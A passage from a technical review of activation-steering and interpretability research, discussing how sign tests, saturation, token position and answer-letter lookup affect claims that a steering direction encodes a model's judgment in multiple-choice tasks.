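| Average of that difference over 45 other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
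| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked. In Qwen, the vector for a different task did at least as well, so success there is weak evidence about what the vector contains. The difference of means in the third row worked in Qwen but had no clear effect in Llama. Both random vectors had effects whose confidence intervals exclude zero, and the one in Llama moved the margin almost a third of the yardstick distance in the wrong direction. Each model was tested with only one random vector, and others might behave differently. The two models also performed different tasks at different strengths, so the models themselves may not explain the contrast.

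Shih and colleagues also added vectors and subtracted them some layers later, so that only the changes produced by the layers in between remained. In all 14 cases they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until late in the network, around block 22 in Qwen and block 18 at the earliest in Llama. The models therefore had not quickly converted the added vectors into a lasting representation of the task. The effect also did not follow the correct answer when they reassigned the output labels.

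In the same paper, an edit based on natural differences did work. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. At the token for this bit, they added the difference between the average hidden states for its two values, restricted to 16 directions, with the sign that would flip the bit. The written token stayed the same, but the model applied the next move to the edited value on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits in 16 random directions did so on about 2%.

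On the first version, adding a function vector to change the bit one way and subtracting it to change the bit the other way also redirected the next state on 64% of new items. This vector was about twice as long as the successful edit and lay mostly outside the 16 directions, so two quite different vectors can have similar effects on the answer.

### What a bidirectional effect requires

Reversing the sign is a fairly weak test because, for small enough α, the margin is approximately linear in α for any direction. Almost any vector that raises the margin when added will therefore lower it when subtracted. This includes random vectors, though their effect is usually smaller.

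Opposite signs must therefore move the margin in opposite directions, but this result needs further support. The margin should keep rising as α increases over a reasonable range on both sides of zero, and random directions of equal length should have little effect. Individual random vectors push the margin up or down by chance, so averaging over them can hide sizeable effects, and the steering direction's effect should lie outside the full range of theirs.

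*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) applied similar criteria to 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Adding a direction for Paris, for example, had to raise the log probability of "Paris" relative to "Tokyo", and random directions had to fail to do so. For the reversal, the researchers added the direction for Tokyo, which had to lower the log probability of "Paris" relative to "Tokyo". This differs from subtracting the Paris direction, because the Tokyo direction can pass the test just by making "Tokyo" more likely.

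Wu and colleagues also found that α is a poor unit for comparing models. The raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the hidden state's length across the Qwen3 models, with no steady relation to model size. With a fixed α, steering seemed to become more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they instead set the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, and chose the layer and fraction using separate concepts, the trend was no longer detectable, although a moderate one remains possible. Between 71% and 100% of the 24 concepts met all the criteria, depending on the model.

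### Why both signs can push the same way

A direction can encode the right content and still appear to work with only one sign. The simplest reason is that the probability of one answer is already near its maximum. If the margin for Yes starts at +4 and steering moves it by four units either way, the probability of Yes rises by less than two percentage points with one sign and falls by 48 with the other. The margin shows both shifts, but a count of changed answers can miss the upward one completely if the model already answers Yes to every question.

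The margin can also saturate. Each layer rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly fixed length before processing it, so as α grows, αv makes up more of the sum and almost nothing of h is left after rescaling. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that as α becomes very large in either direction, a transformer's output probabilities approach a limit that depends on the sign of α but not on the prompt.

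Adding a large multiple of a direction can move the margin the same way whether α is positive or negative. Suppose the margin tends to +2 for large positive α and to −1 for large negative α. If a prompt's margin starts at 0, it rises with positive α and falls with negative α, but if it starts at +5, it falls with both.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied moderate strengths in a simplified model and checked their predictions on eleven language models. As the strength α increases, the probability of most individual tokens rises and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target peak first, which leaves a range of strengths where the target becomes more likely while the output is still varied. The peak occurs at a different α for each prompt, so no single strength suits all prompts.

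Steering often damages the output before it reaches these limits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that expression of a target trait rose at low strengths and then declined, while the coherence and relevance of the replies fell steadily. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, reports an extreme case in which OLMo-2-7B worked as an agent, using tools over several turns. The measured response to steering reached 0.995 at strength 30 but was back at about zero at strength 43, after the text had stopped making sense. Testing only the higher strength would have wrongly suggested that the vector had no effect.

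Pinto compared the effects of steering in chat and in agent use, and could score the ratio of the two effects in five cases. In all five, steering appeared to have a larger effect in the agent setting at one strength and a smaller effect at another. A researcher who tests only one strength per sign therefore can't tell a weak direction from one that needs a different strength, or from one applied strongly enough to cause damage.

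### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector can have a clean bidirectional effect on average even when it has the opposite effect on many individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. For each of 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 questions and added it to Llama-2-7B-Chat on 500 others, mostly with α = 1.

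The average margin moved in the intended direction, but about a third of the individual questions moved the other way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. At 50%, the vector is as likely to move a question the wrong way as the intended way. If adding the vector moves a question the wrong way, subtracting it may well move the question in the direction intended for addition, so the effect can still be bidirectional with its signs swapped. Reporting the share of prompts that move as intended, separately for each sign, would reveal this.

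Braun and colleagues found that two properties of the training data predict how well steering works. The first is whether the difference between the hidden states for a question's two answers points in roughly the same direction across questions. If it does, the average difference resembles each individual one. If the directions are unrelated, the average is short and describes none of them well. The second is how well the two groups of states separate along the line joining their averages. Steering is less reliable where the groups overlap.

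A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), argues that the failures come from the method, because adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a straight line. The evidence is correlational, comes from one fairly old model, and doesn't identify which questions in a set steering will fail on.

### Answer mass and existing preferences

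Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that the outcome depends on which answer the model already prefers. Their main measure is answer mass, the total probability of all replies that give a particular answer. If a model solves a sum 100 times and 70 of the solutions give the answer 12, whatever their wording, the mass of "12" is about 0.7. For multiple-choice questions, they compute answer mass from the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options so that preferences for a position largely cancel out.

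They claim that a vector built to favour correct answers mostly amplifies existing preferences. Let m(a) and m′(a) be the mass of answer a before and after steering, and let G(a) = log(m′(a)/m(a)) be its relative gain. They hypothesize that if a starts with more mass than b, adding the vector gives G(a) > G(b).

For example, suppose a steering vector multiplies the log of the ratio between the two answers' masses by 1.5. If the correct answer starts at 0.7 and the wrong one at 0.3, steering raises the correct answer to 0.78. If the starting values are swapped, the same vector lowers the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.22.

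To test this, Yu and colleagues built vectors for Gemma-3-4B from the average difference between correct and wrong answers on BBQ (social bias questions) and SafetyBench (safety questions). They then applied each vector, unchanged, to questions where the correct answer had more mass and to questions where the wrong answer had more. On both datasets, steering favoured the correct answer in the first group and the wrong answer in the second.

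This is good evidence against reading the vector as a general signal for correctness. But the correct answer already had more mass on every source question, so "correct minus wrong" and "preferred minus less preferred" were the same difference, and the data could not distinguish them. When Yu and colleagues instead built vectors from questions where the model preferred the wrong answer, the vectors pointed nearly the opposite way in a two-dimensional projection, although they were still labeled correct minus wrong. Probes showed a similar pattern. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B, trained only to rank pairs of wrong answers by mass, picked the correct answer on 78% of questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

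The experiment used only positive strengths, from 0 to 0.10. Testing negative strengths would help distinguish the possible explanations, which imply different effects on the margin of correct over wrong.

| Effect of the vector | Model prefers correct, α > 0 | Model prefers wrong, α > 0 | Model prefers correct, α < 0 | Model prefers wrong, α < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours correct answers | up | up | down | down |
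| Amplifies existing preferences | up | down | down | up |
| Damages the model, pulling margins to zero | down | up | down | up |

The available results match the second row. If the last two columns also matched, subtracting the vector would make the model less decided without making it favour wrong answers. Comparing the vector with random vectors of equal length would show whether the sharpening depends on this direction.

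The table also shows a gap in the sign test. On questions that the model already gets right, the first two rows are identical for both signs. If the researcher tested only those questions, a vector that only amplifies preferences would therefore pass as a bidirectional correctness vector. It would also produce a graded response, and random directions would have no effect. Distinguishing the two requires questions where the model leans towards the wrong answer. Amplified preferences might also explain some of the questions that moved the wrong way for Braun and colleagues. Sorting those questions by the model's initial margin would test this.

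### A correctness direction that neither sign could use

Steering in either direction can also leave a model's correctness unchanged. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, writing out each step and going back when it reaches a dead end. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it can compute 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425.

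The model solved about 71% of the puzzles. Probes could predict from its hidden states whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution. Nwadike and colleagues then steered with three kinds of vector: the probe's weights, the difference of means, and a vector optimised to make correct final answers more likely. They tested steering on 256 new puzzles, varying the number of attention heads they steered. The best settings each corrected five wrong answers. One of these used the difference of means and made four correct answers wrong, and another used the optimised vector and made three wrong. A different setting corrected three answers and made seven wrong.

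They also reversed the difference-of-means vector at several points in the solution, using 512 puzzles for each test. Neither sign was consistently better. The interventions did change the model's behaviour, including the length of its solutions and how often it backtracked, so the result can't be explained by the vector being too weak to have an effect.

These counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit. With nine changed answers, only a split of about eight to one or more would be unlikely by chance. But the optimised vector failed, which suggests that a poor estimate of the direction isn't the only problem. A fixed vector can make a particular answer more likely, whereas the correct next step is different in every puzzle. A hidden state may indicate that the search is going well without containing anything that would improve the search.

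### Where to record the hidden states

The derivation of v did not specify which token the states should come from. Braun and colleagues mostly appended each of the two possible answers to the question and read the state at the answer token. Others read the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared such choices in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding the vector the same way each time. The vectors were meant to make the models mention a subject such as coffee, adopt a style, refuse, or write readable nonsense. The table gives the share of replies that were readable and showed the target behaviour.

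| Text from which the states came | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source was the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour but didn't yet contain it. Text that already displayed the behaviour was the worst source when used on its own. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do. The figures are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. However, the last prompt token still outperformed averaged answers when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

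Vectors averaged over a whole answer sometimes work, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because a model partway through an emoji-filled reply is also about to write more emojis. To test this, they computed a direction from states before the behaviour and removed the component along it from these vectors. For vectors from the instruction, question and answer together, the success rate fell from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma. They also used 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of "big", in which nothing is left to continue once the answer has appeared. States from just before the answer again steered much better than averages over text that included it. That comparison changed both the position and the averaging, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of position.

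The advantage may depend on how researchers measure success. Ye and colleagues scored whole replies, whereas Braun and colleagues measured the margin between two given answers. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from the last prompt token did about as well as vectors from the answer token, even though vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosines as low as 0.07.

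Even the state at the last prompt token contains information unrelated to the target, such as the question's topic and the chat format. Ye and colleagues removed some of this information by subtracting the state produced by a prompt with the same final question and opening words but no instruction or examples. In Gemma, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors to 0.86, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative prompts and 0.29 with no subtraction. The matched prompt makes the topic term in the formula for v cancel more completely. It doesn't remove information about the word the model is about to write, so in a multiple-choice question a direction from this position can still contain the answer letter as well as the choice.

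## Choosing an option and choosing its letter

A model's choice would be easier to separate from its letter if the model represented the choice somewhere without the letter. Two accounts of multiple-choice answering differ on whether it does.

On the letter-scoring account, the model links each option's text to its letter while reading, so evidence for the text immediately counts as evidence for the letter. The model answers with the highest-scoring letter, and no hidden state separately represents the winning option. On the lookup account, the model first selects an option, such as the second one, and then finds the letter printed beside it.

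### Shuffling the letters

Suppose a prompt says that an object is grey and lists (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black, (D) brown. The correct option is second and its letter is B. If the letters are shuffled but the texts stay in place, giving (C) white, (A) grey, (D) black, (B) brown, the correct option is still second but its letter is now A. A competent model answers A on either account, so its output can't show which account is correct, but its hidden states might.

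A probe trained on ordinary prompts to identify the winning option has a single output for "B" and "second", because the letters in those prompts are always in order. On the shuffled prompt, where the winner is listed second but labeled "A", the probe gives that same output if the state encodes the option's position. If the state encodes the letter, the probe gives the output for "A" and "first".

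| Where the probe reads | Letter-scoring account | Lookup account |
|---|---|---|
| End of the options | A, if a winner is readable at all | second |
| Last token, late layers | A | A |

A random shuffle leaves an option with its old letter one time in four, so a probe that detects only position should be right about 25% of the time when scored on letters.

Wong and colleagues ran this test in January 2026 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. In one task, the prompt stated the colour of an unnamed object and asked the model to pick that colour from four options. The object was unnamed so that the model couldn't rely on learned associations, such as bananas being yellow. The other task was ARC-Easy, with 2,365 school science questions. Every prompt ended in "Answer: (", so the next token had to be a letter.

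The researchers first trained a probe on the model's state at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. The probe was weak in early layers and strong from the middle of the network onwards. After training on science questions, it also worked on the colour task, with an AUROC of 1.0 in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. Both models therefore seem to mark options as right or wrong while reading them, and to do so in a similar way for quite different questions. The paper sometimes describes the probe's target as the correct option and sometimes as the one the model picks. The difference matters little when the model is mostly right, but it leaves unclear which of the two the mark tracks when the model makes a mistake.

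Wong and colleagues trained a second probe to identify the winner out of four options, training it separately at several positions after the options. At the line break after the last option, the probe reached high accuracy in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy was low until the later layers, where it rose sharply.

Then they shuffled the letters without retraining the probes. At the end of the options, the probes' accuracy collapsed in every layer when scored on the new letter, but stayed high in the middle layers when scored on the winner's place. Near the answer, the probes in late layers followed the new letter almost perfectly but no longer tracked the place. The lookup account predicts this pattern.

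The early half of the result, though, leaves open whether the state also held the letter. Place and letter always agreed during training, so the probe could use whichever was easier to read, and it evidently used place. Training a probe on shuffled prompts would test whether the letter was there too.

### Patching the options

Wong and colleagues tested whether the models use these signals by patching activations from one version of a question (the donor) into another (the recipient) in which two options had swapped either letters or texts. For example, if the donor lists (A) white, (B) grey, the recipient lists (B) white, (A) grey after a letter swap and (A) grey, (B) white after a text swap. If white is correct, the answer is A in the donor and B in both recipients.

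They copied either the whole state at the line break after each of these two options or only its component along the direction of the right-or-wrong probe. They patched this into the option with the same text or the option with the same letter. A score of 1 means the logit of the donor's letter reached its value in the donor run.

| Part copied | Options matched by | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
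|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction | letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Full state | text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Full state | letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues found that copying the probe direction worked only when they matched options by letter, and they infer that this component is coupled to the letter. A simpler explanation, that the direction encodes only whether an option is correct, fits about as well. If so, matching by text should change nothing, because it copies white's high value onto white, which already has one. Matching by letter gives white's high value to grey, which has the letter A in the recipient prompt, and grey's low value to white, so the model should pick grey and answer A. This predicts scores of 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. The observed scores mostly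 lean that way, though Qwen gets less than halfway to 1.

On this reading, the direction needn't contain a letter, and the experiment shows that moving the mark from one option to another changes which letter the model gives. So the model's judgment of each option influences its answer. The lookup account requires this, but the letter-scoring account is also consistent with it if each mark directly affects the score of its option's letter.

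The full state at an option's line break seems to hold the option's letter as well as the mark, and the models can use that letter. When the letters are swapped and options are matched by text, the donor and recipient states share the same colour, place and correctness, and differ only in the letter. Copying the donor states still moved the answer all the way to the donor's letter in Llama and three quarters of the way in Qwen. The gap in the probe result therefore matters.

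Llama's score of 0.18 is hard to explain. Wong and colleagues suggest that the copied state clashes with the surrounding text, but the same clash occurs in the letter-swapped case, where white's state is also placed after "grey" and the score was 0.94. The scores also track a single logit instead of a margin, and the paper reports no random patches of equal size, so part of the change in the logit may be unrelated to the states' content.

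Patching the winner signal worked less well. Wong and colleagues copied the part of the state that the four-way probe reads, which had a negligible effect at the end of the options and at the word "Answer". The effect was large only at the final bracket, where some scores exceeded 1.

The lookup account predicts the early failure with swapped letters, because white is in first place in both prompts and a patch that carries only the winner's place would not change the answer. With swapped texts, the winner's place does change, so the patch should have moved the answer if the models relied on the signal at that position, but it didn't. The models may not use the winner's place there, even though a probe can read it, or other sources of information may outweigh it.

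### Moving the place without the letter

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the lookup account in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, using prompts that separate the correct option's place from its letter. Suppose the donor's correct option is third and has the letter Q. The recipient's letters are K, M, T and W, and its first option is correct. A patch that carries the place should produce T, the recipient's third letter. A patch that carries the letter should produce Q, and one that has no effect leaves the answer as K.

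They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions of the hidden state to swap so that the output matches a prediction. They let it swap 16 directions for the place. At the best layer, the output was the predicted letter in 91% to 100% of tests on a colour task, across three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Easy, the output matched in 88% of tests for Gemma-2-2B and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B.

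These averages include easier pairs, in which only the place or only the letters changed. When only the letters change, the predicted answer is the recipient's own, so a patch with no effect would count as a success. If the three kinds of pair count equally, an average of 84% means at least 52% success on the pairs where both changed, and 91% means at least 73%. Letter scoring alone can't easily explain success on those pairs, because the patch produced a letter that was the answer in neither prompt.

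In Gemma, Mueller and colleagues could move information about the correct option's place in the list at that option's letter token in the middle layers, and at the last token in later layers. The letter comes before its option's text, so the state there can't contain a judgment about that text. At the letter, they presumably moved a record that the option is, for example, third in the list. Wong and colleagues also found that states at the letters cluster by place. Shuffling the letters rearranged these clusters considerably in Qwen and less in Llama, so Qwen may mix a letter's place in the list with its rank in the alphabet.

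### Heads that fetch the letter

The lookup idea goes back to *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), in which Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a much larger model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Results from smaller versions suggested that choosing an option and choosing its letter are separate skills. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts. The largest version scored 68% with letters and 65% with option texts.

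An attention head determines how much to attend to each earlier position by comparing that position's key with a query computed at the current position. Lieberum and colleagues found several heads in Chinchilla, which they called correct letter heads, that attend from the last position to the right option's letter and copy it to the output. The keys alone did not mark the right letter as correct, and the heads could pick it out only by matching its key to the query. The keys seem to encode each letter's place in the list, and the query seems to encode the place of the letter to copy.

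Preliminary patching traced these queries to other heads, called content gatherers, which attend from the last position to the final tokens of the right option's text. The most important content gatherer is in layer 24, and the correct letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40. Together they give a rough outline of the lookup account, in which information about the chosen option reaches the last position and later heads use it to find the letter.

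Lieberum and colleagues could describe this lookup only in part. They compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary prompts. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to combine a general "nth item" signal with something specific to the usual letters. Chinchilla also had heads that mostly attended to one fixed letter whatever the answer was, so some letter-specific processing happens alongside the lookup.

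In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) looked for the layer at which the answer's letter reaches the last position in three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote several versions of each question with the right option in different places, and patched the last position one layer at a time between versions that the model answered correctly. In the 32-layer Olmo-7B-Instruct, patches before layer 24 didn't change the predicted letter, but patches from layer 24 onwards made the model predict the donor's letter. The change came at the same layer for copying colours and for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, although patches at layers 22 and 23 also had small effects on HellaSwag. By patching smaller components, they traced the change at layer 24 to a single attention head.

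They also applied the unembedding to intermediate states and found that the right letter's logit rose most in layers 26 and 29, a few layers after the patch had taken effect. The MLPs raised all the letters' logits about equally. Attention heads created the differences between them, and one to four heads per layer noticeably affected any letter's logit.

Moving the correct option from A to B changes both its position and its letter, so these patches don't show which of them layer 24 supplies. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate states first favoured A to D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the correct symbol at layer 29. Patches from such prompts had a decisive effect only at that layer. Layer 29 was also the key layer when Wiegreffe and colleagues patched from prompts labelled A to D into prompts labelled 1 to 4 and kept the correct option in the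 same position. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position and layer 29 the symbol found there. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a similar late switch with random letters, at layer 23 of 28, but they don't report one for Llama-3.1-8B.

Olmo also seems to learn the lookup as a separate skill. The base model's accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to almost perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when it still did poorly on harder questions.

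### A mark on the correct answer

One proposal for how the model selects an option is that it marks the right option's tokens with a "correct answer" feature, which attention heads then detect. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The paper used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

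The heads that attended to the right option did so largely because its tokens carried a feature for correct answers, and they attended more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed this feature on the tokens of 1945 and added it to those of another option, which changed the model's answer. This experiment used one prompt in one model, but the probe-direction patches by Wong and colleagues amount to a similar experiment on many questions in two other models, with consistent results.

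*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, an online post, objects that such a mark is sometimes impossible. If the question follows the options, the model reads every option before the question, so its state at an option can't encode whether that option is correct. Options can also depend on each other. A model asked which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors can't judge "rock" until it has read the other hand.

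This argument is sound. The mark can't be the only mechanism, because some models still do well when the question comes last. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 91.8% on ARC-Easy in that order, compared with 98.6% when the question came first.

The post also claims, on weaker evidence, that the mark isn't the main mechanism on ordinary prompts. In three combinations of a Llama model and a task, nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer whether the question came first or last. But the post ranked heads by their direct effect on the output, which favours the heads that copy the letter at the end. Two different ways of selecting an option could feed the same lookup, and the post acknowledges that a mark might rely on the same heads or act indirectly. It also examined only combinations with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, and the order mattered far more elsewhere. On one task,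 Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 55.2% when the question came last, as one would expect if the model relied on marks it could no longer make.

Even when a model can mark an option as correct, the mark may not settle the answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2025) argues that models may treat several options as correct and pick the least bad one. If so, the model has to compare the marks, and it can't finish until it has read the last option. Attention suits this job because a head's weights always sum to 1, so a stronger mark on one option takes attention away from the others. A head at the last position could select the winning option this way even if no earlier state encoded which one it was.

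### Choices made before the last position

Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only the last position, which can miss a choice that the model has already made. Suppose a model chooses the second option at layer 14, at the line break after the options, and a head copies this choice to the last position at layer 24. Patching the last position at any layer up to 23 has no effect, because the head still copies the recipient's choice from the recipient's own line break. Patching at layer 24 or later gives a recovery score near 1, so the model appears to decide at layer 24 even though it made the choice at layer 14.

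Patching earlier positions can reveal the choice, but patching only one may not be enough. If a researcher copies the "correct" mark onto grey and leaves the one on white, both options carry the mark and the answer may hardly change. Wong and colleagues avoided this by patching both options at once. Patching the options also has no effect in layers after the heads have taken information from them.

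The same approach could show whether the head at layer 24 of Olmo receives a finished choice or makes the choice by comparing the options. If a finished choice is stored at the end of the options, patching that position alone should move the answer, whereas if the head compares marks, the patch has to change the marks on the options. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, the patches at the options moved the answer and the winner patch at the end of the options did not, which favours a late comparison. However, the winner patch copied only the directions that the probe reads, so the models may have stored a usable choice in other directions at the same position.

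## Moving a decision between answer formats

If a model picks an option and then looks up its letter, an intervention on the choice should still work when the letters change, but an intervention on the letter should not. Researchers test this by building a patch or steering direction with one answer format and applying it, unchanged, to the same questions in another format.

Some format changes are better than others at distinguishing a vector that moves the model's judgment from one that only makes one answer symbol more likely than another. The last column below shows how a vector that only favors a symbol would affect the margin for the intended answer after each kind of change. A vector that moves the model's judgment should keep its effect in every row.

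| Change | Original prompt | Changed prompt | Effect of a vector that only favours a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| New symbols | A = yes, B = no | X = yes, Y = no | disappears |
| Reassigned symbols | A = yes, B = no | A = no, B = yes | reverses |
| Negated question | Is this correct? Yes or No | Is this incorrect? Yes or No | reverses |
| No list of options | A = see a doctor, B = stay at home | What should I do? | disappears |
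| Rewritten question | 7 × 8 = | Seven boxes hold eight pens each. How many pens? | stays the same |

Reassigning the symbols and negating the question best distinguish a vector that moves the judgment from one that promotes a particular answer token, because the two then move the margin in opposite directions. Tests with new symbols or free text are less conclusive, since a vector that moves the judgment may also fail there if the model is bad at the new format. Rewriting the question can't distinguish the two, because the answer is the same token in both versions, but it does test whether the model works out the answer in the same way.

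### A direction that stays with its letter

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, reassigned the answer letters on NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompts listed A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. For each of the three pairs of labels, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between hidden states over up to 2,048 matched pairs of situations. They read the states at the last token of the prompt, about three quarters of the way through the network, and added the direction at the same place. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

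The direction from taboo to expected comes from prompts in which "expected" is always C and "taboo" is always A, so it could contain the judgment, the letter, or both. Gao and colleagues then changed the key to A = expected, B = taboo, C = normal without changing the direction. Steering along it should now raise A relative to B if it contains the judgment, and C relative to A if it contains the original letter, even though C now means "normal".

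The transferred signal favored the original letters over the intended labels. Averaged over the four models and three pairs of labels, the margin for the original letters rose by 3.00, while the margin for the intended labels fell by 0.33. These are changes in log probability, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length. The other keys gave similar results.

| A | B | C | Change for the original letters | Change for the intended labels |
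|---|---|---|---|---|
| taboo | normal | expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected | taboo | normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal | expected | taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal | taboo | expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo | expected | normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected | normal | taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A direction that only favoured letters would score lower than −0.33, so this result doesn't mean that the taboo-to-expected direction contains no judgment. Suppose it raises C by 1.5, lowers A by 1.5 and leaves B unchanged. Under the changed key, A means "expected" and B means "taboo", so the margin for the intended labels falls by 1.5. The same arithmetic gives −1.5 for the other two pairs of labels.

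The last three rows, where two labels swap places, allow a rough estimate of how much of the push follows the judgment rather than the letter. If the pushes on letters and labels add up, and are equally strong for all three pairs of labels, then averaging over these rows removes the label push from the letter margin and the letter push from the label margin. The average margins are 3.63 for letters and 0.92 for labels, and their sum, 4.55, is close to the 4.63 measured with the original key. On this estimate, about a fifth of the effect followed the judgment.

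Prompts without letters provide further evidence for that fifth. When the model had to answer with the label itself, the same direction raised the margin for the intended label by 2.85. It also worked with made-up codewords ("wug means expected") in all 12 combinations of model and label pair. So the direction carries some information about the judgment, but the original letters have a larger effect when they are available.

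### Symbols, rows and 108 conditions

In all six keys C is on the third line, so an apparent preference for C could be a preference for the third line. To separate the two preferences, Gao and colleagues crossed six assignments of labels with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six orders of the lines. This gives 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 conditions for each direction and test pair. They treated C, Z and 3 as equivalent because each is the third symbol in its set.

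Suppose the prompt now lists "Z. normal", "X. expected" and "Y. taboo", in that order. If the taboo-to-expected direction follows the judgment, it should favour X over Y. If it follows the symbol's place in its series, it should favour Z over X, as it favoured C over A. If it follows the option's line position, it should favour Y, on the third line, over Z, on the first.

| Model | Judgment | Symbol | Line |
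|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol had a larger effect than the line in every model, and a larger effect than the judgment in every model except Qwen. But most of the symbol effect came from the original letters. In Mistral, it was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. The direction therefore mainly favours particular tokens, and more weakly favours their counterparts in other series. Gao and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model has an abstract representation of "third symbol".

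The task was hard for these models, which chose the dataset's label on only 47% to 51% of items without steering, where guessing would give 33%. If the model's judgments often disagree with the dataset's labels, a direction built from those labels can't contain much of the model's judgment. But symbols also won, on average, on the 309 test pairs that at least one model classified correctly under all six keys, so errors don't fully explain the result.

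### The part of the direction that moves the letters

Gao and colleagues then tried to identify which part of the steering direction was responsible. For each training prompt they computed a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the hidden state most increases one letter's logit relative to another's. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, covered more than 90% of these gradients. The researchers split the steering direction into the part inside the subspace spanned by these directions and the remainder.

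The part inside had 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the original letters. The remainder kept 1.0% of the effect.

This result is less striking than it looks because, for small pushes, only the part of a vector along the gradient can change the margin between letters, whatever that part encodes. A judgment that reaches the output through the letters would therefore have to lie in the subspace too. The random control is more informative. Random vectors inside the subspace, with the same length as the steering component, changed the answer probabilities almost as much overall but hardly favoured the original letters. So the component's exact direction within the subspace matters, not just the fact that it lies there.

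A vector averaged from the gradients alone, scaled to the steering direction's length, had nearly twice that direction's effect on the original letters (0.42 against 0.22 on a probability scale). That vector only raises one letter relative to another. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a steering vector at the last layer points along the difference between two labels' unembedding vectors. Adding that steering vector is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus to one label's logit on every prompt. The paper suggests checking for this by measuring the angle between the steering vector and the unembedding difference.

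### Where the judgment wins

Depth made a large difference. Gao and colleagues extracted and added directions at four depths, scaling them to equal length within each model and label pair. At half depth, the directions affected the intended labels more than the original letters, but from 62.5% of the depth onwards, the effect on the original letters was larger.

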